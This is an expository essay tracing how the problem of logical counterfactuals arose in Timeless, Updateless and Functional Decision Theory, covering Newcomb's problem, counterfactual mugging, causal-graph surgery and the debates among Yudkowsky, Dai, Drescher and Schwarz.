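# How the logical counterfactuals problem arose in Timeless and Updateless Decision Theory

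## Background: how can a deterministic program ask what would happen if it chose otherwise?

A logical counterfactual is a claim about what would follow if a fixed computation returned an output that it does not return. The problem of logical counterfactuals is to say which of these claims are true and how an agent could work this out in time to act on it. The problem belongs to decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, and took shape mainly between 2009 and 2011 on the community blog LessWrong and a small private mailing list.

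The simplest case is a program that uses no randomness and chooses whether to return 1 or 2. It estimates the payoff of each and returns the number with the higher estimate, which is 1. To estimate the payoff of returning 2, it has to calculate what would happen if it returned 2. But its code determines its output as firmly as arithmetic determines 7 + 5, so no run of the same code on the same input returns 2. The supposition that it returns 2 therefore contradicts the program itself, unlike "if it had rained yesterday", which describes something that could have happened.

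Formal logic's "if A then B", the material conditional, can't be used to rank the program's options, because it is true whenever A is false. Since the program returns 1, "if it returns 2, the payoff is a million dollars" and "if it returns 2, the payoff is zero" are both true. Adding "the program returns 2" as an assumption makes things worse, because the code already implies that it does not, and a contradiction implies every statement, a principle logicians call explosion. For example, "it returns 2" implies "it returns 2 or the moon is made of cheese", and since it does not return 2, it follows that the moon is made of cheese.

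An agent can run into the same trouble without reading its code, just by knowing that it chooses well. Gary Drescher, who wrote *Good and Real*, gave an example that Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, took up in his 2009 post *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*. An agent has options A1, A2 and so on, each worth the number in its name. After valuing A7 at 7, the agent considers A6. It reasons that if it chooses A6, then A6 must be worth at least 7, because it maximizes utility and knows of an option worth 7. The conclusion follows from its premises but is false, because A6 is worth 6. Drescher concluded that counterfactual reasoning needs a rule for what to hold fixed and what to let vary.

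Everyday speech has a second kind of "if". In the comments below the post, Yudkowsky used the Kennedy assassination to show the difference. Someone who learns that Oswald did not shoot Kennedy concludes that somebody else did, yet on the usual view, if Oswald hadn't shot him, nobody would have. Choosing requires the second kind of conditional. Under Robert Stalnaker's 1968 account, "if A were true, B would be true" is true when B holds in the nearest possible world where A holds. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* notes, the account also makes the conditional true when A holds in no possible world. This code returns 2 in no possible world, so every claim about what would happen if it returned 2 again comes out true.

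### Newcomb's problem and the two older theories

The difficulty is easy to overlook in most choices, because one can imagine the act changing and nothing else. It is clearer in Newcomb's problem, which physicist William Newcomb devised and philosopher Robert Nozick discussed in print in 1969. An agent can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one that holds $1,000. A reliable predictor, whom LessWrong writers call Omega, has already predicted the choice. Omega put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty.

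| | Omega predicted one box | Omega predicted two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Evidential decision theory (EDT) ranks acts by how good it would be to learn that one had performed them, weighing each outcome by its probability given the act. If Omega is right with probability p whatever the agent does, taking one box is worth p × $1,000,000, and taking two is worth (1 − p) × $1,000,000 + $1,000. At 99% accuracy, these values are $990,000 and $11,000, so EDT takes one box. It does the same for any p above 0.5005.

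Causal decision theory (CDT) ranks acts by what they would physically cause. In a 1972 letter to David Lewis, Stalnaker proposed replacing the probability of a state given an act with the probability of the conditional "if the agent were to do this act, that state would obtain." Allan Gibbard and William Harper published a developed version in 1978. In Newcomb's problem, the prediction has already been made, so the chance that the opaque box is full is the same for both acts, and taking both boxes always adds $1,000. Drescher illustrates the appeal of this reasoning in his book with a friend who can see into the opaque box. Whatever the friend sees, they will advise taking both boxes to end up richer.

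Philosophers objected to EDT with the smoking lesion problem, in which the same gene causes both a taste for cigarettes and cancer, and smoking itself is harmless. EDT seems to recommend not smoking in this case, merely to avoid bad news about one's genes.

One-boxers leave richer than two-boxers, which counts against CDT. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, CDT's defenders reply that the problem rewards irrationality. They can grant that it is rational to cultivate beforehand a disposition to take one box, and still hold that the act itself is irrational. That distinction has some force for people, who can act out of character, but much less for a deterministic program, because its disposition is its code and its act is whatever the code outputs.

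Gibbard and Harper, and Lewis in 1979, observed that a Prisoner's Dilemma between psychological twins is a Newcomb problem for each of them. Each twin does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect, and each expects the other to think the same way. Defection looks attractive because of the outcome in which one twin defects and the other cooperates. That outcome is unlikely for human twins, but it is impossible if the twins are two copies of one deterministic program with the same input.

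### Surgery on a causal graph

CDT depends on its counterfactuals, but Yudkowsky complained that the versions he had read treated them as "mana rained from heaven". The computer scientist Judea Pearl had a procedure for computing them. A causal graph has a node for each variable and arrows from causes to effects, and an equation gives each node's value in terms of its direct causes and some background factors. To find out what would happen if a variable X had the value x:

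1. Delete the equation that normally determines X, and with it every arrow into X.
2. Set X to x.
3. Recompute whatever lies downstream of X, using the remaining equations.

*Testing Identifiability of Causal Effects* (2013), a 1995 paper by David Galles and Pearl, uses a garden sprinkler as its example. The season affects both the rain and the sprinkler. Someone who sees the sprinkler running can infer that the season is dry and that it probably hasn't rained, but someone who turns it on can infer neither, because the act overrides the season's influence on the sprinkler. Mathematically, the probability of the sprinkler's state given the season is dropped from the product of probabilities, and the other terms stay. Upstream variables keep the values or probabilities they had. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2022) describes the general method as keeping the actual world's background conditions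 and modifying its causal laws.

In Newcomb's problem, the agent's source code influences both the agent's act and Omega's prediction, which determines what is in the opaque box. To evaluate a choice, causal decision theory (CDT) cuts the causal arrow from the code to the physical act, sets the act to "one box" or "both boxes", and recomputes the payoff. The act doesn't affect the contents of the opaque box, so the box is full with the same base-rate probability q either way. Taking one box is then worth q × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth q × $1,000,000 + $1,000, which is $1,000 more for every q. An agent that knows it reasons this way should expect Omega to know it too, and should therefore put q near zero, but CDT still recommends taking both boxes.

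Yudkowsky thought using the base rate was an error in the calculation. He thought CDT made the same error in the smoking case, although it gives the right answer there. A person who acts on the desire to smoke does not have the base-rate chance of cancer. A causal theorist can answer that the calculation compares what each act would bring about and isn't meant to forecast the agent's winnings.

That answer is harder to accept when Omega predicts by running a copy of the agent's program. Surgery on the physical act then describes a world in which the program returns "both boxes" in Omega's simulation but "one box" when the agent faces the boxes, even though the code and input are the same. The obvious repair is to vary the computation's output everywhere it runs. Yudkowsky did this by giving the output its own node in the causal graph, while Wei Dai, in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, relied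 on an unspecified "mathematical intuition" to work out the consequences of each output. Either way, the agent now has to suppose a mathematical falsehood, and physical laws don't determine what would follow from it.

In 2018, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz questioned whether the falsehood is necessary, in response to a later theory by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. One could instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A." Some possible agents do choose A, so the supposition contradicts nothing in mathematics. This seems a good option for people, who don't know exactly how they decide. But a program with access to its own source code would have to set that knowledge aside, and would then need a rule for what else to set aside, which is Drescher's question again.

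A deterministic program can be uncertain about its own output until it has finished computing it. This is logical uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about a fact that logic or arithmetic already fixes. Someone who knows how to compute the millionth digit of pi but has not done so is logically uncertain about that digit. Logical uncertainty lets an agent consider each possible output while it deliberates, but the agent still needs a way to work out what each output would bring about.

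### Forerunners and venues

Dai had encountered a form of the problem three years before the LessWrong discussions. On March 29, 2006, Dai posted *proper behavior for a mathematical substructure* (Dai, 2006) to everything-list, a mailing list about theories on which all possible universes exist. Dai asked readers to think of a decision maker as a piece of mathematics. Ideally, such an agent would identify the structure that corresponds to itself, find the larger structures that contain it, and decide which of those it cares about. For each of its options, it would then "deduce the consequences on that structure of me taking that option", and choose the option whose consequences it preferred. This deduction involves logical counterfactuals because a mathematical structure that contains the agent already contains the agent's choice, so for every option but one the agent must deduce consequences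 from something false.

Brent Meeker, another member of the list, objected that Dai's agent seemed both to be a structure and to stand outside it making decisions. Dai replied that he was simply a structure that decides, and that he could not skip the deciding by deducing the result in advance. If there were a method for predicting one's own decisions, someone could build an AI that applies the method to itself and does the opposite. This argument rules out a method that works for every agent, though perhaps not self-prediction by a particular agent that would not defy the prediction. It explains why deliberation isn't pointless, but Dai's message has no rule for deducing what would have followed from the rejected options.

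Drescher's *Good and Real* came out that May. According to his later summary on LessWrong, the book discusses a version of Newcomb's problem with two simulations of the agent. It argues that the agent should give up the $1,000 even when the large box turns out to be empty, because the same policy would have earned the agent a larger reward if a random event had gone the other way. He called his argument ad hoc and said that the more formal foundation he wanted had been elusive.

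Issa Rice's *Timeline of decision theory* records that Dai later called his message "a 2006 proto-UDT", referring to the Updateless Decision Theory he proposed in 2009. It also lists a 2002 discussion in which Hal Finney raised ideas that Dai considered close to some of those behind Yudkowsky's theory. Both comparisons were made in hindsight, but the text of the 2006 message supports the "proto-UDT" label, because the agent it describes chooses by working out what its decision implies in every structure it cares about.

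The discussion moved from mailing lists to LessWrong as its participants did. According to the *Timeline of Wei Dai publications*, Dai announced everything-list in January 1998 and also posted to the Extropians and SL4 lists before he began writing on LessWrong in 2009. Yudkowsky had started the site that February. Vladimir Nesov and Vladimir Slepnev, who posted as cousin_it, became regular contributors on decision theory there, and Drescher joined in August.

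Some of the work then moved to a Google group called decision-theory-workshop. Slepnev called its members a "small clique", and one LessWrong reader remarked that the list could go weeks without a message. The list was private, so outsiders know its content mostly from reposts and later recollection. In May 2011, for example, Slepnev published, with Drescher's permission, a problem that Drescher had sent to the list in April 2010. Dai proposed a theory there in 2011, for which the *Timeline of decision theory* has to rely on comments he wrote in 2014 and 2016.

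## Timeless Decision Theory: the output of a computation as a node in a causal graph

Yudkowsky outlined his theory in August 2009 in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, after Dai asked why he hadn't mentioned earlier that it mainly concerned logical uncertainty. Under the theory, an agent should choose as though it controlled the output of the abstract computation it implements, wherever that computation runs, including in simulations. Yudkowsky described the post as a list of starting ideas and thought a real explanation would take a small book. He added some of the missing reasoning in a reply to Drescher the same month, and later wrote a paper of more than 100 pages, *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010).

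### The calculator argument

Suppose two calculators leave Earth, one for Mars and one for Venus, both set to compute 123 × 456. An observer has inspected every part of both machines but hasn't done the multiplication. If the calculator on Mars then shows 56,088, the observer can conclude that the one on Venus does too, without waiting for light to travel between the planets.

Sealed envelopes allow the same kind of inference. If an envelope on Mars and another on Venus contain copies of the same letter, opening one reveals what is in the other. But someone who read the letter before it was copied learns nothing new about one envelope by opening the other. The general rule for such cases in causal graphs is called d-separation. If neither of two variables causes the other, and an observer knows the state of all their common ancestors and of none of their common descendants, then any remaining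 uncertainty about one must be independent of the uncertainty about the other.

The calculators violate this rule if the graph contains only physical things. The observer knows the complete state of both machines and of the factory that made them, so the two displays should be independent, but the observer still treats them as perfectly correlated. To keep the rule, the graph needs another common parent that the observer has not seen. Yudkowsky took this parent to be the result of 123 × 456. He made it a logical node, which stands for the unknown output of a known computation. It behaves like an ordinary hidden cause even when the machines are unreliable. If two calculators show 56,088 and a third shows 56,086, most people would conclude that the answer is 56,088 and the third machine made an error.

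The 2010 paper restates the argument in terms of bets. Two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, compute 678 × 987, and a trustworthy source has narrowed the answer to 669,186 or 669,168. Each number has a 50% chance of appearing on each screen. Without a logical node, the two screens are independent, so the graph implies a 50% chance that they disagree. But Yudkowsky points out that a person might happily pay $1 for a ticket that wins $10 if Mongolia shows 669,186, yet wouldn't pay ten cents for one that wins $100 if Mongolia shows 669,186 and Neptune shows 669,168.

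The paper also describes the node more carefully than the posts do. The node represents the observer's ignorance, and Yudkowsky denies that it commits him to a Platonic calculation that acts on physical machines. A being that knew every consequence of its beliefs would not need the node. He also distinguishes computations from algorithms. "Multiply by X" is an algorithm, whose output depends on its input, while 678 × 987 is a computation with a single output. The node for an agent's decision therefore has to represent the agent's program together with its inputs.

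So far, this concerns only prediction, and Yudkowsky acknowledges that an observer could accept logical nodes and still choose by causal decision theory. TDT also needs the claim that an agent should evaluate its options by surgery on the logical node for its own decision.

### The formula, applied to Newcomb's problem

Yudkowsky wrote the rule as follows:

argmax over A in Actions of Σ over O in Outcomes of Utility(O) × P(this computation yields A □→ O | rest of universe)

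- A is one of the outputs the agent is considering, and O is one of the ways things could turn out.
- Utility(O) measures how much the agent values O.
- "This computation" is the one that is evaluating the formula, so the formula refers to itself.
- The box-arrow □→ stands for a counterfactual, which the agent computes by setting the logical node to A and recalculating everything downstream.
- P(… | rest of universe) is the probability that O would follow, given what the agent knows about everything else, including the starting state of its own computation.
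- Σ adds up the results over all outcomes, and argmax picks the A with the highest total.

With surgery, the agent assumes each possible output in turn and never has to derive its own. The self-reference therefore doesn't lead to an infinite regress in which the agent must predict its output before choosing one.

The paper's version of Newcomb's problem has an agent called Andy, a human mind running on a computer. The experimenters copy Andy just after 7 a.m., run the copy to see what it chooses, and fill or empty the opaque box accordingly. Andy chooses at 8 a.m. The graph has one logical node for the output of Andy's computation, with arrows to the copy's choice and to Andy's own. Another arrow runs from the copy's choice to the contents of the box. Andy can then evaluate the options:

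1. Take the state of his computation at 7 a.m. as known.
2. Cut the logical node off from its parents and set it to "one box". The copy takes one box, the experimenters fill it, and Andy takes one box, for $1,000,000.
3. Set the node to "both boxes" instead. The copy takes both, the experimenters leave the opaque box empty, and Andy gets $1,000.

The computation therefore returns "one box", both in the copy and in Andy.

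Yudkowsky contrasts Andy with Bob, a causal decision theorist who has watched a thousand games. Bob can tell what is in the box from what each player chooses. When his own turn comes, he cuts the graph at his physical act, which leaves the prediction unchanged. Yudkowsky objects that Bob describes himself with a different graph from the one that worked for everyone else, and that he imagines a world in which one computation has two different outputs.

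Andy, too, imagines something impossible when he considers taking both boxes, since his computation returns "one box". Yudkowsky answers that Andy doesn't yet know which of the worlds he imagines is impossible, whereas Bob can see the inconsistency in his. The paper calls supposing a different output for a computation that is still running "the confusing singularity at the heart of decision theory". Whether a contradiction is visible depends on how much the agent has worked out, so this distinction rules out Bob's way of imagining the alternatives but doesn't by itself determine what follows from the alternatives Andy imagines.

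A TDT agent recalculates everything downstream of its computation's output, even facts it has already observed. In Parfit's Hitchhiker, a driver finds someone dying of thirst in the desert and offers a lift only after predicting that the person will pay $100 on reaching the city. Once there, a selfish agent that follows CDT or EDT keeps the money. A TDT agent pays, even though it can see that it is already in the city, because it reasons that if its computation had returned "don't pay", the driver would have left it in the desert.

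### Why the worse option doesn't look better

Drescher's agent inferred that if it chose A6, then A6 had to be worth at least 7. This inference runs backward, from the output to the comparison of values that produced it. In a TDT graph, that comparison is upstream of the logical node. The agent cuts the node off from its parents before setting it to A6, so supposing that it chooses A6 implies nothing about how the options compared. The agent then counts only the downstream consequences, which are worth 6.

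In *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky accepted that an outsider who learned that this agent had chosen A6 should infer from that evidence that A6 was at least as good as A7. But he held that the agent must not reason this way while evaluating its options.

To handle the smoking lesion problem, Timeless Decision Theory also assumes that the agent knows its starting state, including its liking for cigarettes. That liking already provides any evidence about the gene that smoking could provide, so the agent can smoke without learning anything more about the gene. Yudkowsky conceded that his formulation of the theory didn't cover agents that can't observe their own utility functions.

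Drescher proposed an alternative, metacircular decision theory, in which the agent chooses which facts to ignore when it reasons about hypothetical actions, keeps the choice that leads to the best outcome, and repeats until the choice no longer changes. Yudkowsky replied that the agent needs some theory to judge which outcome is best, and that agents that start with different theories may end up with different ones. For example, an agent that starts with CDT at 7 a.m. would adopt TDT for predictions based on its code after 7 a.m. and keep CDT for earlier ones, because changing its code can't physically affect a prediction already made. Drescher called his proposal hastily specified and TDT the most promising decision theory he knew of.

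### Who draws the graph?

In all of these examples, a person reads the story and draws the graph. The theory specifies how an agent should use a graph that includes computations, but not how to construct one. Yudkowsky acknowledged this in the first outline, writing that the theory still lacked ways to draw graphs with computations that have uncertain results, depend on other computations, correlate with them imperfectly, or reason about them abstractly without simulating them. He still considered the theory an improvement on a causal decision theory that took all its counterfactuals as given. He also noted that finding unknown causal structure is extremely hard for machines even without logical nodes.

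Anna Salamon's September 2009 post, *Decision theory*, shows how much depends on the way the causal graph is drawn. It compares three nodes on which an agent could perform Pearl's surgery. One is the agent's "innards", the physical circuitry between its senses and its actions.

| Node the agent sets | What changes in Newcomb's problem | Choice in Newcomb's problem | Prisoner's Dilemma with a distant agent that runs the same algorithm |
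|---|---|---|---|
| Its physical action | The act and its effects | Both boxes | Defects |
| Its innards | The act, and what Omega finds when it scans the agent | One box | Defects, unless its innards physically affect the other agent |
| The output of its algorithm | The act, and the result of Omega's simulation | One box | Cooperates |

The method of calculation is the same in every row, so the results differ only because of the choice of node. They also depend on the arrows in the graph. One commenter imagined an Omega that predicts by looking only at a dot on the player's forehead. A red dot always goes with a brain disorder that makes people answer "one box" to everything, and everyone with a healthy brain has a blue dot and has taken both boxes. Omega's record is as good as in the original problem, so a list of past predictions and choices can't distinguish the two cases. But the prediction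 now depends on the dot, and the commenter concluded that all three agents should take both boxes.

Nesov objected in the comments to speaking of one abstract computation behind several physical processes. He preferred to relate the processes to one another directly, because it can be impossible to tell whether two programs always return the same results. This is a practical difficulty for an agent that has to draw its own graph, since it must decide whether two programs share a node.

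The 2010 paper also considers a harder case than copies, a predictor that is right 999 times in 1,000 without running Andy's code. Such a predictor is possible in principle because a shortcut can sometimes give a computation's answer, as when the young Gauss found the sum of the numbers from 1 to 100 without adding them one by one. If the shortcut provably gives the same answer as Andy's computation, the two can share a node. If it is only probably right, Yudkowsky draws an arrow from Andy's logical node to the prediction, with some chance of error. He justifies the direction by noting that a change in Andy's computation would change the prediction, while the prediction has no such effect on the computation.

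Yudkowsky calls this reasoning "somewhat ad-hoc" and attributes the problem to causal graphs. They suit chains of physical mechanisms, where knowing a late link makes the earlier ones irrelevant to what follows. In a chain of proof, however, if A implies B, B implies C and C implies D, then anyone who knows A can already derive D. The paper also does not specify how to assign probabilities to the outputs of unfinished computations, and Yudkowsky suggests asking a human mathematician for now.

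### Drescher's objection: controlling a digit of pi

In an email to Drescher, Yudkowsky had defined computation D as depending on computation C if supposing various outputs for C lets the agent infer something new about D's output. Drescher published a counterexample in *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)* in February 2010.

Both boxes are now transparent. The predictor's module D determines whether the agent would take only the large box on seeing $1,000,000 in it, and its module E determines whether a certain very distant digit of pi is zero. The agent knows which digit it is but can't compute it, and thinks there is a 10% chance that it is zero. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in the large box if exactly one of the two answers is yes. The agent sees the $1,000,000 in the box.

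The agent can now infer that if it takes one box, D's answer was yes, so E's was no and the digit isn't zero. If it takes both, D's answer was no, so E's was yes and the digit is zero. Since the agent infers different things about E when it supposes different outputs for its own decision, E depends on that decision according to Yudkowsky's definition. A TDT agent must then treat the digit as something it controls. If it wants the digit to be zero badly enough, for example because it has bet heavily on zero, it will take both boxes to bring that about.

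But the digit is zero with the same 10% probability whatever the agent is disposed to do. Its disposition affects only how often it finds the million, which is 90% of the time for an agent that would take one box and 10% for an agent that would take both. As with A6, the agent mistakes something it can infer from its choice for a result of the choice. This time surgery doesn't help, because the faulty link is in the graph before the agent cuts anything.

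Yudkowsky agreed that this part of the theory was unfinished. One of his two suggestions for finishing it was a complete graph of mathematics that records which facts make which others true. Drescher doubted that the idea was coherent. He added that an agent with a general method for mathematical counterfactuals could use it to work out what would follow from each choice, and would not need TDT's causal graph. Dai remarked that his own theory worked roughly this way.

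Yudkowsky preferred the other way, treating mathematical facts differently depending on how the agent learned them. The agent knows only from looking into a box that exactly one of D and E is true, so it should draw arrows from D and from E to the box's contents. If it then supposes a different decision, D and the contents change, but E stays as it was. Yudkowsky found that the same rule handled a case in which Omega truthfully tells an agent that the agent and its opponent will make the same move in a Prisoner's Dilemma. The opponent is only a piece of paper with "Defect" written on it. Under the rule, the agent doesn't treat the paper as something it controls, so it defects.

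Drescher replied that the line between mathematical reasoning and physical observation isn't firm. Someone who reads the output of an automatic theorem prover learns a mathematical fact by looking at a screen. Conversely, the predictor could tell the agent, whose eyes are shut, that the laws and starting conditions of the universe mathematically imply that the box contains a million dollars. The agent would then have, as a mathematical fact, the same information it would get by looking in the box.

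He also saw that the proposal was circular, because it gives special treatment to observations that depend on the agent's decision, but was supposed to explain what depends on the decision. Yudkowsky admitted that his rule looked ad hoc and that he could only hope it was a special case of something more elegant. He also explained that the output of the decision is "ultimately just as constant" as the digit of pi. Changing either makes the model equally inconsistent, even though it seems natural to hold the digit fixed and let the decision vary. Rewording the definition is therefore not enough to solve the problem in Drescher's example, because a better definition has to treat two mathematical constants differently, and there is no purely logical reason to do so.

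### Functional Decision Theory and Schwarz's question

In 2017, Yudkowsky and Soares presented a successor, Functional Decision Theory (FDT). Schwarz refereed a version of their paper for a philosophy journal and later published his criticism as *On Functional Decision Theory*. He writes that an agent following FDT considers what would happen if the theory's decision function returned A or B for the problem at hand. For every output but one, this means supposing a mathematical falsehood. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this but don't explain how to compute probabilities under such a supposition, which they flag as the main open question for FDT.

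Schwarz proposes that the agent instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A". Salamon's table suggests the best reply. This supposition resembles setting the agent's innards, because it concerns a contingent fact about one agent. That is enough when Omega scans the agent, because the agent's kind then causes the prediction, but a distant copy would stay the same if this agent were of a different kind. For the agent and its copy to change together, the supposition must be about the computation they share, and a deterministic computation has only one possible output.

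This reply will persuade only those who want copies to cooperate. Schwarz thinks that a prisoner facing her clone should confess, and that FDT's supposition is too broad. In his example, a person knows that they would be miserable as a parent, and has reason to believe their father followed FDT in the same situation. If FDT recommended against having children, the person would probably never have been born. They prefer a miserable life to none, so FDT recommends having children. In Schwarz's view, they end up with a much worse life than a follower of CDT would have.

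Schwarz also doubted that anyone knows how to suppose a mathematical falsehood. Mathematicians do so in proofs by contradiction, but a contradiction implies every claim, including every claim about the boxes. TDT partly answers this, because surgery removes the equation that fixes the agent's output, and the agent hasn't yet derived a contradiction from the rest of what it knows. But the rest includes elementary arithmetic, which already implies the true output. Schwarz therefore argued that an agent that stays certain of arithmetic while supposing a different output has incoherent probabilities.

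Even if some method avoided the contradiction, the agent would have to decide what else changes when it supposes a different output. Suppose that FDT's function returns B for one problem and B′ for another. Schwarz asked whether an agent that supposes the function returned A for the first problem may still hold B′ fixed for the second. If not, FDT could recommend an act in one problem because of the benefits of a different act in another.

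## Updateless Decision Theory: counterfactuals left to a "mathematical intuition module"

In March 2009, five months before Yudkowsky outlined TDT, *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) described a case that Yudkowsky later listed among his theory's unsolved problems. Omega tosses a fair coin, which lands tails, and asks the agent for $100. Omega, who is always honest, explains that it would have given the agent $10,000 if the coin had landed heads, but only if it had predicted that the agent would pay on tails. The agent will never meet Omega again, and paying changes nothing else in reality.

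Once the coin has landed tails, paying looks like a pure loss of $100. Before the toss, however, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, while refusing is worth nothing. An agent that knew about the game in advance could commit itself to paying by signing a contract that would fine it $1,000 for refusing. Nesov ruled this out by having the agent learn of the game only after the toss. He also made the coin deterministic, so that nobody could justify paying by appealing to parallel quantum worlds where it landed heads.

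After seeing tails, an agent that updates gives heads a probability of zero, so the $10,000 drops out of its calculation and the good policy becomes a bad act. According to LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*, the recommendations of the two older theories depend on when the agent can commit. An EDT agent agrees to pay if it can commit before learning how the coin landed. A CDT agent agrees only if it can commit before Omega scans it for the simulation, because its choice can't affect a scan that already exists. Both refuse after seeing tails, unless they suspect that they are the simulation.

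Readers of Nesov's post disagreed about whether to pay. One imagined Omega apologizing that it would have handed over $10,000 if its simulation of the agent hadn't refused to pay. Anyone would then wish to be the sort of person who pays, and such a person has to pay when asked. Another objected that the coin had already landed, so paying could no longer raise the chance of a prize. A third invented "No-mega", which gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. If the agent has a chance p of meeting No-mega and otherwise meets Omega, a policy of paying is better only when $4,950 × (1 − p) exceeds $10,000 × p, or when p is below about 0.33. An agent that doesn't update therefore has to keep weighing possibilities it has ruled out.

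Yudkowsky wanted to decide as if he didn't know how the coin had landed. In July 2009 he wrote that he had no good formal way to let a decision made in one state of knowledge determine the decision in another.

### Dai's algorithm

Dai supplied a formal way that August in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. He asked readers to put themselves in the place of an AI's decision algorithm, S, which works as follows:

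1. S has access to its own source code and receives an input X, a string that contains all its memories and sensory data. It has to return an output string Y.
2. S comes with a list of programs P1, P2 and so on that it cares about. Each is a possible version of the universe, and some of them run S as a subroutine.
3. Each program has an execution history, E1 for P1, E2 for P2 and so on. A utility function U gives a value to every combination ⟨E1, E2, …⟩.
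4. For each possible output Y, S forms a probability distribution P_Y over these combinations, which represents how likely each one would be if S returned Y on input X.
5. S returns the output Y* that maximizes Σ P_Y(⟨E1, E2, …⟩) × U(⟨E1, E2, …⟩), summed over all combinations.

Step 4 contains all the counterfactuals. Dai left it to what he called a "mathematical intuition", which he assumed S had. He described how to handle logical uncertainty as an open problem, and expected utility as a placeholder until someone solved that problem. A second open problem was how to translate a person's preferences about the physical universe into preferences about programs.

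Dai distinguished between the computational and logical consequences of S's output. Computational consequences follow from the programs that call S. Any program that runs S on input X receives its output Y, and S can trace what the program does next. Logical consequences are broader because a program might instead call S′, which has different code but always gives the same answer as S. Choosing an output for S therefore also determines what S′ returns. The relation can be partial, as when S′ returns only the first bit of S's output or agrees with S on only some inputs.

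Dai's default list of programs was very wide. The physicist Max Tegmark had proposed that every mathematical structure also exists physically. Dai thought a general decision theory should allow for this possibility, so the agent would have preferences about all of mathematics and "optimize" whichever parts depended on its decisions. The module would then need to assess logical consequences in any area of mathematics.

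The algorithm never updates explicitly, but it often acts as though it did. In Dai's example, balls are drawn without replacement from an urn holding five red and five white balls, and S must give the probability that each ball is red. Its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual color. After one red ball, S's next answer affects the score only in runs that began with a red ball, so S can ignore the other runs without setting their probability to zero. The second ball is also red in 4/9 of the runs that began with red, so answering 4/9 gets the best average score, just as it would for an agent that updated. In counterfactual mugging, S can't ignore the other outcome, because what happens if the coin lands one way depends on what S would return if it landed the other way.

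Yudkowsky congratulated Dai on possibly solving one of his open problems, but found some of the implications startling. Suppose a coin is flipped. If it lands tails, one person wakes in a red room. If it lands heads, one copy wakes in a red room and a googolplex of copies wake in green rooms. A person who wakes in a red room might conclude that the coin almost certainly landed tails, but Dai's agent would act as if the chance were still 50%. Yudkowsky also wanted to check whether the theory worked when a digit of pi replaced the coin, and whether anyone could formally say when an agent's decision correlates with that of a copy in a world the agent's evidence has ruled out.

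### The mugging in numbers

Dai wrote counterfactual mugging as a short program, with heads and tails swapped from Nesov's version. The agent starts with $100. On heads, the program runs S, and the agent loses $100 if S returns "give $100". On tails, the program runs a predictor, and the agent gains $10,000 if the predictor's answer is that S would pay on heads. Utility is the average of the two final balances.

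Let a be the module's probability that Omega predicts payment, on the supposition that S pays, and b the same probability on the supposition that S refuses. If S pays, the balance is 0 on heads and averages 100 + 10,000a on tails. If S refuses, it is 100 on heads and averages 100 + 10,000b on tails. The expected utilities are therefore:

- Paying: 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (100 + 10,000a) = 50 + 5,000a
- Refusing: 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (100 + 10,000b) = 100 + 5,000b

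Paying is better only if a − b is greater than 0.01.

| Module's view of the prediction | a | b | Value of paying | Value of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always matches S's output | 1 | 0 | 5,050 | 100 |
| Usually matches | 0.99 | 0.01 | 5,000 | 150 |
| Barely tracks it | 0.51 | 0.49 | 2,600 | 2,550 |
| Has nothing to do with it | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2,550 | 2,600 |

The threshold is low, so the agent pays even if it thinks Omega is a poor predictor. But the decision depends on a and b, and the theory includes no method for computing them. If the predictor runs S on "heads", the agent can trace the call and find that a is 1 and b is 0. If the predictor uses different code, the agent has to work out how its own output is related to that code's output. Dai wrote only that the agent should pay if the module finds that paying makes a prediction of payment sufficiently more likely.

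Since S returns only one output on "heads", at least one of the two numbers depends on a logical counterfactual. Not updating removes the problem of what to do with observations, but it does not solve the problem of logical counterfactuals.

### Does the agent need a causal graph?

After Yudkowsky outlined TDT, Dai tried to identify how their theories differed. He called Yudkowsky's approach "causal" and his own "evidential". To evaluate a strategy T, Dai's agent would provisionally take "S is logically equivalent to T" as an axiom, then recompute its logical uncertainties and expected utility. This seemed simpler to Dai, who asked what causal graphs added and admitted that he knew very little of Pearl's work.

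Yudkowsky replied that TDT split Dai's module into two parts. The first, which he called "still magic", constructs a causal graph. The second uses Pearl's method to update the graph on the supposition that the agent's output is Y.

Dai thought he could avoid Drescher's A6 error without a graph. His agent would replace S with "return A6" in the world-program, run it, and find a payoff of 6. He added that this assumed the mathematical intuition module worked that way. Yudkowsky granted that an agent able to simulate all of reality except itself might not need causal graphs. But a real agent's computer is part of the universe the agent has to simulate. The computer's transistors exert a gravitational pull on their surroundings, and their exact states depend on a calculation that the agent hasn't finished.

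Yudkowsky also held that the module had to keep the agent from inferring, while it was still deciding, that A6 had scored highest. He said it would be very interesting if Dai could find a non-causal way to reason about pure logical uncertainty.

Dai later returned to the question after reading a paper by Pearl. He did want the module to assume that A6 scored highest, so that it would predict that a similar agent facing the same decision would also choose A6. Once the prediction was complete, that assumption "pops off the stack", and a separate routine would evaluate the predicted outcome. He saw no step where the assumption could do harm.

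This works for A6, whose payoff is 6 regardless of why the agent chose it, but it fails when the bad inference changes the prediction itself. In another of Drescher's examples, someone who crosses the street only when it is safe could infer that if they cross, it must be safe. A module that makes this inference predicts a safe crossing even when a car is coming, so the valuation routine gives a high value to an outcome that wouldn't happen.

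Replacing S with "return 'cross'" and running the program would avoid this mistake, because the car is still in the program. But substitution traces only computational consequences. To find logical consequences, such as what a predictor with different code will answer, the agent has to reason about what its output implies, and it needs a rule for which inferences to allow. Yudkowsky was right that Dai's module needed such a rule. Dai also had good reason to ask what the graphs contributed, since someone has to draw the right arrows before Pearl's procedure can start.

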